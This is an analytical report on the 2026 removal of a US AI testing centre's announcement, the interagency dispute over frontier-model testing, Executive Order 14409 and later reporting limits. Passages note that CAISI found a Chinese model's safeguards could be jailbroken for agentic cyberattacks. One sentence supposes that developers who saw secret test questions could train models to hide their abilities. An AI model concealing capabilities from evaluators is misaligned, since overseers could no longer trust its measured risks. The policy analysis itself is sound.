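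News reports from the time confirm that such an order was being prepared. Before CAISI's announcement, the *New York Times* reported on a possible order under which a working group of technology executives and officials would design the vetting process, according to Axios. On 11 May the *Post* reported that Trump could soon sign an order on AI security.

The White House scheduled the order's signing for 21 May, thirteen days after the probable date of the removal. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported. He issued a version of the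 order on 2 June.

The order CNN's sources described was therefore real, but it is less clear what the conflict was. The order planned for 21 May would have set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, which is close to what CAISI had just announced. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. If so, the White House is unlikely to have objected because the order was about to take testing away from CAISI, unless the draft changed substantially between 8 and 21 May.

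Two other conflicts seem more likely. The White House may have wanted the president to announce the government's testing arrangements, in which case CAISI's announcement came too early. Or officials may still have been arguing about which agency would do the testing and on what terms, and did not want a government web page to appear to settle those questions. Both are guesses, but they fit the White House official's comment to Axios about announcements coming from the president.

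CNN's explanation that CAISI had got ahead of the president is incomplete. If that were the only problem, NIST could have restored the page on 2 June, when the problem ended, but it does not seem to have done so. The broader instruction to stay quiet, which CNN also reported, better explains why the page stayed down. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, gives some support for that instruction, reporting that in June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the new order.

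The *Post* and CNN may well be describing the same event. Cairncross's office may have objected because of the planned order, or at least given the order as its reason, but no outlet has reported that whole sequence. Both organisations say the White House was responsible. This is good evidence, though perhaps not as good as two fully independent reports would be, because the two may have spoken to some of the same people.

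### What CAISI's staff were told

On 13 May, Axios reported that CAISI's staff "were told to take down the page with no explanation", citing "a source familiar with the situation". Nearly three weeks later, The Next Web made the same claim in almost the same words. It gave no source for the claim, although it credited Axios elsewhere in the article for the draft order. The claim probably came from Axios, so the two reports should count as one anonymous source.

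Transformer also wrote in July that the department had removed the material "without explanation", which could mean only that it gave no public explanation.

Axios's source and CNN's sources both said that CAISI was instructed to remove the page, which would mean the removal was not CAISI's own idea. Their accounts are hard to reconcile on whether CAISI was given a reason. CNN's sources said the White House had given one. Fall or another manager may have heard about the planned order and passed on only the instruction, or staff may have learned the reason after Axios published. One of the accounts may also be wrong on this point.

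### Who could have ordered the removal

The page was on the website of NIST, which answers to the commerce secretary. A White House office that wanted the page removed would ordinarily have had to ask the Commerce Department, and CNN described the intervention as a request. But a report in October suggested that Cairncross might have had a more direct way to get it removed.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. Its source was a senior Commerce official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months before the report on 12 October was mid-April, around three weeks before the announcement and shortly before the trouble over Burns, though "six months" is presumably a round figure.

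If the arrangement was in operation by 8 May, Cairncross could have told CAISI to remove the page as one of its managers, without having to persuade Lutnick. The removal would then look more like a disagreement among CAISI's managers than the White House overruling a department. The announcement would also be harder to explain, because a co-manager would expect to see something this important before it was published.

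There are good reasons to doubt that the arrangement was so firm. Reuters' summary mentions an invitation, but not whether the two men accepted it or what powers came with it. The source's department was about to lose some of its control over CAISI, and the source had an interest in showing that Lutnick had been willing to share. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce were a reason to bring CAISI's leadership closer to the White House.

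PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a recent request for CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. This creates a further difficulty, because people who had been working under Cairncross and Kratsios since April would hardly have needed such a request in the autumn.

The most likely explanation is that co-management was loose in May. A call from Cairncross's office would have had a lot of influence at CAISI, but the office may not have had a routine way to check what CAISI published. This is again an inference, and no published account names who gave or received the instruction.

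### How the other explanations fare

A technical fault is the least likely cause. Faults often affect more than one page, but only the announcement disappeared, and its old link began redirecting to CAISI's home page. NIST would have had good reason to repair the page, since many news articles linked to it. A fault would also have been an easy and harmless explanation to give Reuters, but officials declined to comment. Axios's source described an instruction to staff. The announcement was still missing from CAISI's news list seven months later, too long for an accident to explain.

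A much more plausible explanation is that CAISI published the announcement without proper clearance from the White House. Some senior White House figures had not heard in advance about Burns's selection two weeks earlier, according to a *Post* report quoted by Slashdot (2026), a technology news site. In both cases, the department made a decision about CAISI and the White House seems to have reversed it within days.

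The page stayed up for about three days, which slightly weakens this explanation. The agreements were national news on 5 May, so an official who had not approved the announcement would have learned of it almost at once. A spokesperson also answered questions from Axios about CAISI's partnerships that day, which suggests that the release was planned.

The uproar over Hassett's comparison with drug approval may explain the delay in removing the page, because an announcement about government testing that had seemed acceptable on Tuesday could have become embarrassing by Friday. The order of events fits, but no source has linked the removal to Hassett's interview, and nobody has reported whether the White House saw CAISI's text beforehand. Poor vetting of the text would in any case explain why the page was published, and is compatible with both the *Post*'s and CNN's accounts of why it was removed.

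Another possibility is that officials worried about the details, especially the references to classified testing and to models with reduced safeguards. The word "sensitivity" could refer to this concern. NIST's emailed bulletin stayed online, which is consistent with this explanation because the bulletin left out those passages.

One difficulty with the security explanation is that NIST could have cut the web page down to the bulletin's two paragraphs, but it removed everything instead. The details were also not very secret. Anthropic had described giving government testers unprotected models in 2025, and in the May text NIST disclosed only that the agreements supported classified work, not what that work involved. If the line about classified environments did cause offence, a more plausible reason than security is that CAISI appeared to be claiming responsibility for work that the intelligence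 agencies also wanted.

The most consequential explanation would be that the administration was backing out of the agreements. The refusal to tell Axios whether the programme was continuing made this a reasonable suspicion in May, but later reporting points the other way. If the administration were backing out, one would expect testing to stop or slow down, and perhaps the companies to say that their deals were under review. In July, however, two sources familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it always had. In August CNN reported that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact, partly because of the centre's "existing agreements".

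The administration appears to have pulled back from publicizing CAISI's work, and a reader of its website could easily have mistaken that for an end to the work. However, Transformer's sources spoke about frontier testing in general, so their account does not establish that Google, Microsoft and xAI each kept supplying models after the page disappeared.

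## The dispute over which agency tests AI models, May and June 2026

When CAISI announced its new agreements, White House officials were already discussing whether another part of the government should do the testing. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to lead national security assessments of AI models (Insurance Journal, 2026). Cairncross's office wanted to give much of that work to the intelligence agencies, Commerce officials resisted, and some of the president's allies opposed any government review. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and did not mention CAISI.

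### The plan for an intelligence centre

The *Post* reported on 11 May that Cairncross's office had proposed a large centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's spy agencies, to evaluate new AI models. MEXC quotes the report's passage on this at length. Published accounts of the plan seem to give no budget, staff numbers or legal basis, and do not explain what would have happened to CAISI.

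The office had considered at least one other arrangement. On 4 May, the day before CAISI's announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Two sources said it was fairly far along, and one said work on it had started before Mythos came out. *The New York Times*, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reported another option in which the NSA, Cairncross's office and the Director of National Intelligence would oversee reviews. Each version put security agencies in charge, but nothing was settled. On 7 May, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that the reviewing role could go to CAISI.

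An intelligence centre would have taken over the most important job the AI Action Plan gave CAISI. CAISI might have kept its agreements and its research, but it could hardly still have called itself industry's primary point of contact for testing. NSA specialists were already helping with CAISI-led tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. Under the new plan, the intelligence agencies would presumably have led the tests with CAISI's help.

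Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. One source told the *Post* that some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought it had to be. Others wanted companies to submit their models for review as a condition of winning government contracts, according to Mitchell. Chris McGuire, a former technology aide at the National Security Council, said the administration was "re-litigating everything on AI policy".

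### Company trust and secret knowledge

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if the intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so it could plan attacks using the unprotected models that developers give CAISI.

Companies had some reason to worry about this. Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* quotes a *New York Times* report that the administration was studying whether new models had hacking abilities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use. A developer with customers in Europe or Asia might not want them to learn that a US intelligence agency had its model, without safeguards, for a month before launch.

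A civilian tester can also publish more of what it finds. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's open reports helped outside researchers and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He was responding to news that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results.

The NSA's reported testing of Mythos weakens the argument about trust. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) cites several people who said the NSA had been testing the model. Anthropic presumably agreed to this, even though it was then in court against the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. If Anthropic would still work with the NSA, other companies might too, though Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to mend its relations with the government.

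CAISI's size was another problem. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) asked whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might arrive during a 90-day window. It cited Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months.

Security officials could argue that hacking is the NSA's speciality. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on 12 May that it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools. Testers with access to secret intelligence may know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, so they can better judge whether a model's new skill would make a real difference.

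CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said the intelligence agencies' earlier looks at new models had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to test models on its own. This is a good argument for more independent testing, which CAISI's testers could also do.

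The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because its job is to help American companies compete. The *Post* noted that moving the testing to the intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of the security risks. But the NSA would have a conflict too, because if a model found a flaw in software that a foreign government used, the agency might want to exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. If the results were classified, outsiders would have trouble finding out about this.

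Himes's argument shows that the NSA needs access, but not that an intelligence agency should run the whole system. He also said that Commerce should have a role. Budd likewise praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let it work with CAISI. But sharing the work would not settle which agency receives a model first or which decides whether it is dangerous, and both sides wanted those powers.

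### Objections to any review

Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, led the opposition to a formal review. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow American developers and help China catch up, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which relayed Politico's reporting.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported a voluntary review but conceded much of this. A company that takes part may release its model later than a rival that does not. If officials help choose which organisations get early access, they can favour some over others, and those left out may be less prepared for attacks. They thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

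The administration's treatment of Anthropic strengthens the third objection. After the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk over a contract dispute, other developers could reasonably wonder what would happen if they turned down a "voluntary" request. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly noted that companies could face legal and financial trouble if they released a model without the government's approval.

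Without a formal process, officials still make demands, but they do so privately and case by case. Dean Ball, Frazier's co-author on the May plan for voluntary testing, has called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein feared that a serious AI-enabled attack would then lead to hurried and much harsher rules.

### The National Cyber Director's office

Cairncross's office was responsible for turning these competing demands into a policy, though it would not have tested models itself. Four current officials and five industry representatives doubted that it could produce one, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026). Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and head of a foreign aid agency, and neither he nor his chief of staff had a background in technology. At some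 meetings with companies, he gave a short introduction and left his chief of staff to run the rest. One question his office sent to companies was "What is the most effective role for the government?"

*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) examined the office's design as well as its director. Congress created the office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government but gave it few powers. It cannot direct other agencies' cybersecurity spending, and its influence depends largely on whether the president trusts its director. Cairncross told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity, but several security professionals endorsed him, including the first person to hold the job.

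Reports differ on how many people worked for him. Frazier gives 85 full-time employees, the number in Trump's budget plan. The plan would also cut the office's funding by $3 million. Politico's sources put the staff at roughly three dozen, compared with nearly 100 under Biden, and said only a small group worked on policy. The figure of 85 probably includes empty posts.

Wiles, the chief of staff, did trust Cairncross. A former national security official told Politico that the White House's top priorities therefore went through his office, whereas his more experienced predecessors had struggled to be heard. By Frazier's account, this should have made the office effective. But Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, played an outsized role in writing the AI order, and that he and Cairncross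 disagreed about who was responsible for what.

Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and other critical services. Frazier treats this as a sign that Cairncross opposed stronger action, which he finds hard to reconcile with Cairncross's earlier support for sharing information with companies. There is little evidence that Cairncross opposed stronger action outright. Three officials told Politico that his office had tried to rush the order through before other agencies were comfortable with its wording, and that those agencies had objected so strongly that the first draft was "effectively torn up". An office with few experts and little formal authority could easily be slow to write a draft and then try to rush it through.

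Frazier wanted the president to fund more technical staff and wanted Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it had done for the US Trade Representative on trade. These changes might have reduced the quarrelling over the order, but they would not have shown whether CAISI or an intelligence agency was better at testing models.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

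On 8 May, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that did not require government approval for new models, a setback for supporters of compulsory review. Mitchell reported that an earlier draft would have required companies to give officials early access, but that by 20 May the plan was for voluntary vetting only. Her sources said the plan put off deciding what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

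The security agencies were in a stronger position. Shortly before the planned signing, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might run classified tests of models before release, and described this as a sign that the administration wanted the intelligence community to lead.

According to Axios, Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between the evening of Wednesday 20 May and the next morning. Trump called off the ceremony on Thursday 21 May. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Neither Cairncross nor Bessent had any warning. Gizmodo also relayed the explanation that the best-known chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

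Sacks reportedly argued that the order was unnecessary because leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Less than two weeks earlier, the White House had reportedly made CAISI take down its announcement of three of those agreements.

Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative supporters had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation showed that a voluntary system was the most this White House would accept.

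### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) divides the work as follows.

| Task | In charge | Agencies and officials to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Create classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early access, within 60 days | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through the director of NIST |
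| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA and others at the Pentagon |
| Set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, within 30 days | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in the classified tests. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release it to "other trusted partners", which they choose with officials. These partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before others could exploit them.

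Under the order, this period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public release could come later. Several news reports instead described it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still be within the terms of the order.

The framework is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from using the section as their authority for such requirements, but does not take away powers they have under other laws. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) therefore overstates the clause in reporting that the order forbids agencies to impose them.

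Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company could decline the programme but not the label. He wrote on X that the NSA would decide using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His objection is right for a model that is already public, but the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model unless the developer, or someone else with access, let the agency use it. The order attaches no penalty to the label and does not specify what happens if a test goes badly or the government runs out of time.

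The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI could contribute through the director of NIST when the three lead agencies designed the tests and the framework, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST or the Commerce Department when it decides which models are covered. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, said that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Commerce Department would not discuss the omission, and a White House spokesperson said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

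The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with companies. It covered only hacking abilities, so it did not affect CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons. But Mythos had made hacking the government's most urgent concern about AI, and the order gave the NSA the main decision on it.

The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May, which Gizmodo published, does not mention CAISI either, so CAISI did not lose this role in the last-minute revisions. The Next Web had reported that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. The omission helps explain why the White House might have thought CAISI's announcement clashed with the planned order, which CNN's sources later gave as the reason for removing it.

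The draft and the new version are nearly identical. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison, found two notable changes. One cut the access period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The other added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. This gave the secretary, Lutnick, a formal place in the process but no power to decide anything. Defense One reported that the reference to the director of NIST was also new, but the draft had already named the director.

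Press accounts had made the May draft sound stricter than the leaked text. Axios reported on 20 May that companies would share models "at least 90 days" before public release, but the leaked text has "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners. Sources may have described an earlier version or misread the draft.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, since Trump had signed practically the same document. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect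 Americans.

Cairncross's office did not get the intelligence centre, as the order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, so the security side got much of the authority it wanted without a new institution. Treasury's lead role is harder to explain by expertise, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest it reflected Bessent's influence. The Brennan Center questioned whether CISA was ready, since the agency had no Senate-confirmed director and had lost about a third of its staff to the administration's cuts.

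The rivalry continued after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, issued ten days earlier, had ruled out licensing under its own terms, but export controls gave Commerce another way to restrict a model without waiting for the classified tests. The move restored Lutnick's standing in the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It also deepened the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross, whose head of policy was about to leave. In mid-June Cairncross and Fall were both holding technical meetings on AI in Washington.

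## The testing centre and the agreements after the removal, June to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Google, Microsoft or xAI had withdrawn from its testing agreement, or that the government had cancelled one. But neither CAISI nor the three companies appear to have named a model that CAISI tested under those agreements. CAISI also became less open about its dealings with American developers, partly because of an instruction it received in June.

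### The June instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, about a month after the announcement disappeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order of 2 June. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*'s article. Zakrzewski had linked the removal of the page to Cairncross's office, so some of the same people may have been involved in both decisions.

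The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed public report could add to that danger, because attackers might learn from it which model was best at breaking into a particular kind of system or which safeguards had failed. But CAISI could have left out such details and still told the public how capable a model was. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards in the same week as the *Journal*'s report, so potential customers had good reason to want an independent assessment.

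Rivalry between agencies may have mattered too. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. New reports from CAISI would have made the duplication more obvious.

In its published reply, the White House did not dispute the story or explain why CAISI had to stop publishing. Liz Huston, a spokeswoman, told the *Journal* that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". The instruction seems to have covered only publication, since Gizmodo expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

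Senator Budd objected in a letter dated 26 June, which his office released four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, and only copied Lutnick, along with four other officials. Budd evidently thought that the White House now decided what CAISI could publish.

Budd argued for open reports mostly on the grounds of American competitiveness, not the public's right to know. But he also pointed out that the June order lets the NSA director decide when to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers. If CAISI published no reports, outsiders would depend heavily on what an intelligence agency chose to tell them.

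Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which left officials free to withhold anything they considered dangerous. He cited CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek models as examples. Anyone can download those models, so attackers can already test them. The examples are therefore strong support for publishing reports on downloadable Chinese models, but weaker support for publishing results on an unreleased Google or xAI model that CAISI would have received in confidence.

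On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, NIST posted CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Budd had praised evaluations of this kind. No source connects the publication with his letter, and officials may simply have finished reviewing the evaluation.

The assessment covered both dangers the *Journal* had mentioned. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks when it worked as an agent, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other downloadable Chinese models, but CAISI warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can still get round its safeguards.

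By mid-July, then, either the pause had ended or officials were not applying it to Chinese models. CAISI was again publishing findings about hacking and biology, so the subject matter alone cannot have prevented publication.

In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block on CAISI's reports. Budd had asked about this seven weeks earlier, although the Associated Press later wrote, in the article carried by ABC News, that Congress started asking in August. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI before either of them asked, the week before the *Journal* reported the pause.

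### Evidence that the testing continued

The developer's own report on a model is often the best place to look for evidence that it was tested. These reports, often called model cards or system cards, describe a new model's abilities and safeguards and sometimes credit outside testers. xAI, by then also trading as SpaceXAI, published two in the summer of 2026.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, covers hacking, biology and chemistry. Its sections on those subjects do not mention CAISI or any other government tester.

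xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and revised five days later, disclosed that the company had given "an unrestricted configuration" of the model to "third-party evaluators". The evaluators confirmed xAI's own findings on hacking, that Grok 4.6 had improved somewhat on Grok 4.5, mainly at defending systems and fixing flaws and less at carrying out complete attacks. The July card's section on hacking had no such passage.

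CAISI said developers frequently supply it with unrestricted models, so it could have been one of the evaluators. But private security firms do similar work, and xAI did not identify the evaluators or say when they received the model. The timing matters because the May agreement was supposed to give CAISI access before release.

xAI also thanks fourteen evaluation partners by name in the card, and none of them is a government body. This is weak evidence against a CAISI test, because xAI was thanking organisations that had run benchmarks and shared results, and a government tester working in confidence might not want to be listed. OpenAI and Anthropic had written publicly about CAISI's tests in 2025, so companies could discuss the work under at least some earlier agreements. The renegotiated terms may be stricter. xAI may also have preferred not to publicise its work with a centre that the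 White House had told to keep quiet.

Even less information is available about Google and Microsoft. No known statement from either company identifies a model that CAISI tested after May.

The case that the agreements survived therefore rests on reports about CAISI's work as a whole. Transformer's two sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models, and in October Reuters still described evaluating advanced models as its job. The companies would also have gained little by leaving, since nothing in the public record shows that the agreements required them to delay a launch or fix a flaw. No outlet appears to have reported a departure, though rivals and critics would have had good reason to publicise one.

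Most likely, all three agreements remained in force and CAISI kept receiving models from at least some of its five partners. That is less than the May announcement promised. A voluntary agreement can stay in force for years while a company submits nothing, or submits a model only two days before launch, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening.

### Fall's resignation and the August framework

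Chris Fall resigned in July, about three months after becoming the centre's director. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, replaced him as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent replacement "in the coming weeks", Axios reported.

The department gave no details about why Fall had left, Johnson reported in the CyberScoop article *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. This is believable, because the department had to find Fall in a hurry after the White House removed Burns. But if the department had planned the handover, it would probably have had a successor ready. Fall left soon after the missing page, the June order and the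 pause on publication, any of which might have made the job less attractive, though no source has reported that they were the reason.

Johnson also wrote that the White House had "elevated" CAISI's work as one of the main ways to decide which frontier models represent a real jump in ability. But the June order had given the formal decision to the NSA and did not mention CAISI. The two could be consistent if the White House wanted CAISI's measurements but did not want CAISI to announce them or make the decision.

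The order's 60-day deadline for a voluntary testing framework fell on Saturday 1 August, and the White House announced on Monday 3 August that the framework was finished. But it did not release the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also did not disclose how the government would measure models or when companies would start using the framework.

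Keeping the test questions secret makes sense for security, because developers who saw them could train their models to do well on them or to hide what they can do. It is less clear why the start date or the basic procedure had to be secret. Three months after CAISI's May announcement, the public knew less about the new system than it had briefly known about the old one from that announcement, which had left out a lot but had named the companies and described how testing usually worked.

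The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how the framework affected CAISI's agreements. A company might have to submit the same model to both CAISI and the NSA, or CAISI might do part of the testing for everyone. In October, Reuters wrote that CAISI "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say what the role was. If Reuters is right, officials had given CAISI back some of what the order had left out.

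### A new name and a move toward the White House

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order led to CAISI's second change of name in sixteen months but gave the centre no new powers. CAISI probably changed its name within two weeks of the order, since Reuters was using the new one by 12 October. NIST's main page on AI, which dates from 2017, now has the title *Super intelligence* (2017), and the agency last edited it the day after the order.

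Six companies also signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to implement it, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

On 12 October The Information reported a more important change for CAISI: the administration would transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, the report cited a White House official and did not name the three. CAISI had only about thirty staff and no permanent director, so they could easily have been most of its leadership.

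The same month, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI "czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the US ahead. In the spring, Cairncross's office had wanted to put a testing centre inside Clayton's organisation. The appointment gave Clayton a say in AI policy across the government but did not put him in charge of CAISI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP's 8 November article did not name. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at CAISI. It is unclear whether the three officials ever moved, or whether the informal reporting replaced the planned transfer.

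Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared officials would alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could do this kind of work. The article, as published by ABC News, compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI regularly tests American models, but it does not regularly publish the results or set national standards for them.

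CAISI never had much independence, although the article called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The White House had apparently already removed a director, taken down an announcement and paused CAISI's reports while the centre was still part of Commerce. Moving its staff would have made such interference easier and less visible. So far there is no public evidence that anyone changed the results of a test.

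Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. This is a reasonable hope. If CAISI's leaders had worked alongside Cairncross in May, they would probably have learned of his office's objections before publishing the announcement. Kratsios, one of the two officials the three would report to, had already told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources. But Congress sets the budget, and an informal reporting line costs the White House nothing. CAISI's allocation had not changed when the Associated Press wrote about it.

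The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said instead that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

### CAISI's work and leadership by December

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which was too sweeping. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's news included the July report on GLM-5.2, a joint project with the British institute, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Two other items used CAISI's new name, so they date from the autumn: guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI systems, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what someone could already do.

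CAISI's partners could also publish. On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. The questions concern knowledge that someone could use either to make a useful material or to cause harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

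The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. CAISI could have done something similar with its own evaluations after June, publishing the overall results and withholding the sensitive material. But Scale ran these tests under a research agreement from February 2025, so they do not show whether CAISI was using its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. When FedScoop asked about other work with CAISI, Scale would not share details.

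There was still no regular account of how American models performed in CAISI's own tests. None of the summaries that NIST had added to the list since June named an American developer's model. CAISI had published few such evaluations before the pause, so the loss was smaller than the Associated Press implied, but the public now had more reason to want them.

The search for a permanent director took much longer than the department had expected. Raman was still acting director on 8 November, more than three months after Fall's resignation, and NIST's list included no announcement of a successor in early December. CAISI was inviting comments on its uplift guide until 22 February 2027.

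## Rules on removing federal web pages

No federal law clearly required NIST to warn the public before removing CAISI's announcement or to explain the removal afterwards, but NIST did have to keep a copy. Its emails about the removal are probably federal records too, and a freedom of information request could make some of them public.

### Whether NIST had to give notice

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to give "adequate notice" when they start, substantially change or end "significant information dissemination products" (44 U.S.C. § 3506(d)(3)). The act does not define "significant" or specify how much notice is adequate.

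In 1996, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the act, gave examples of what makes a product significant. Government lawyers quoted them in the Office of Personnel Management's *Status Report* (2025), a court filing about removed health pages. A product may be significant because a law requires it, it costs a lot, the public has a continuing interest in it (as with a key economic indicator), or people need it at a particular moment (as with a monthly crop report on its release day). OMB told agencies to consider whether the public saw a product as important, but left the decision to "agency judgment".

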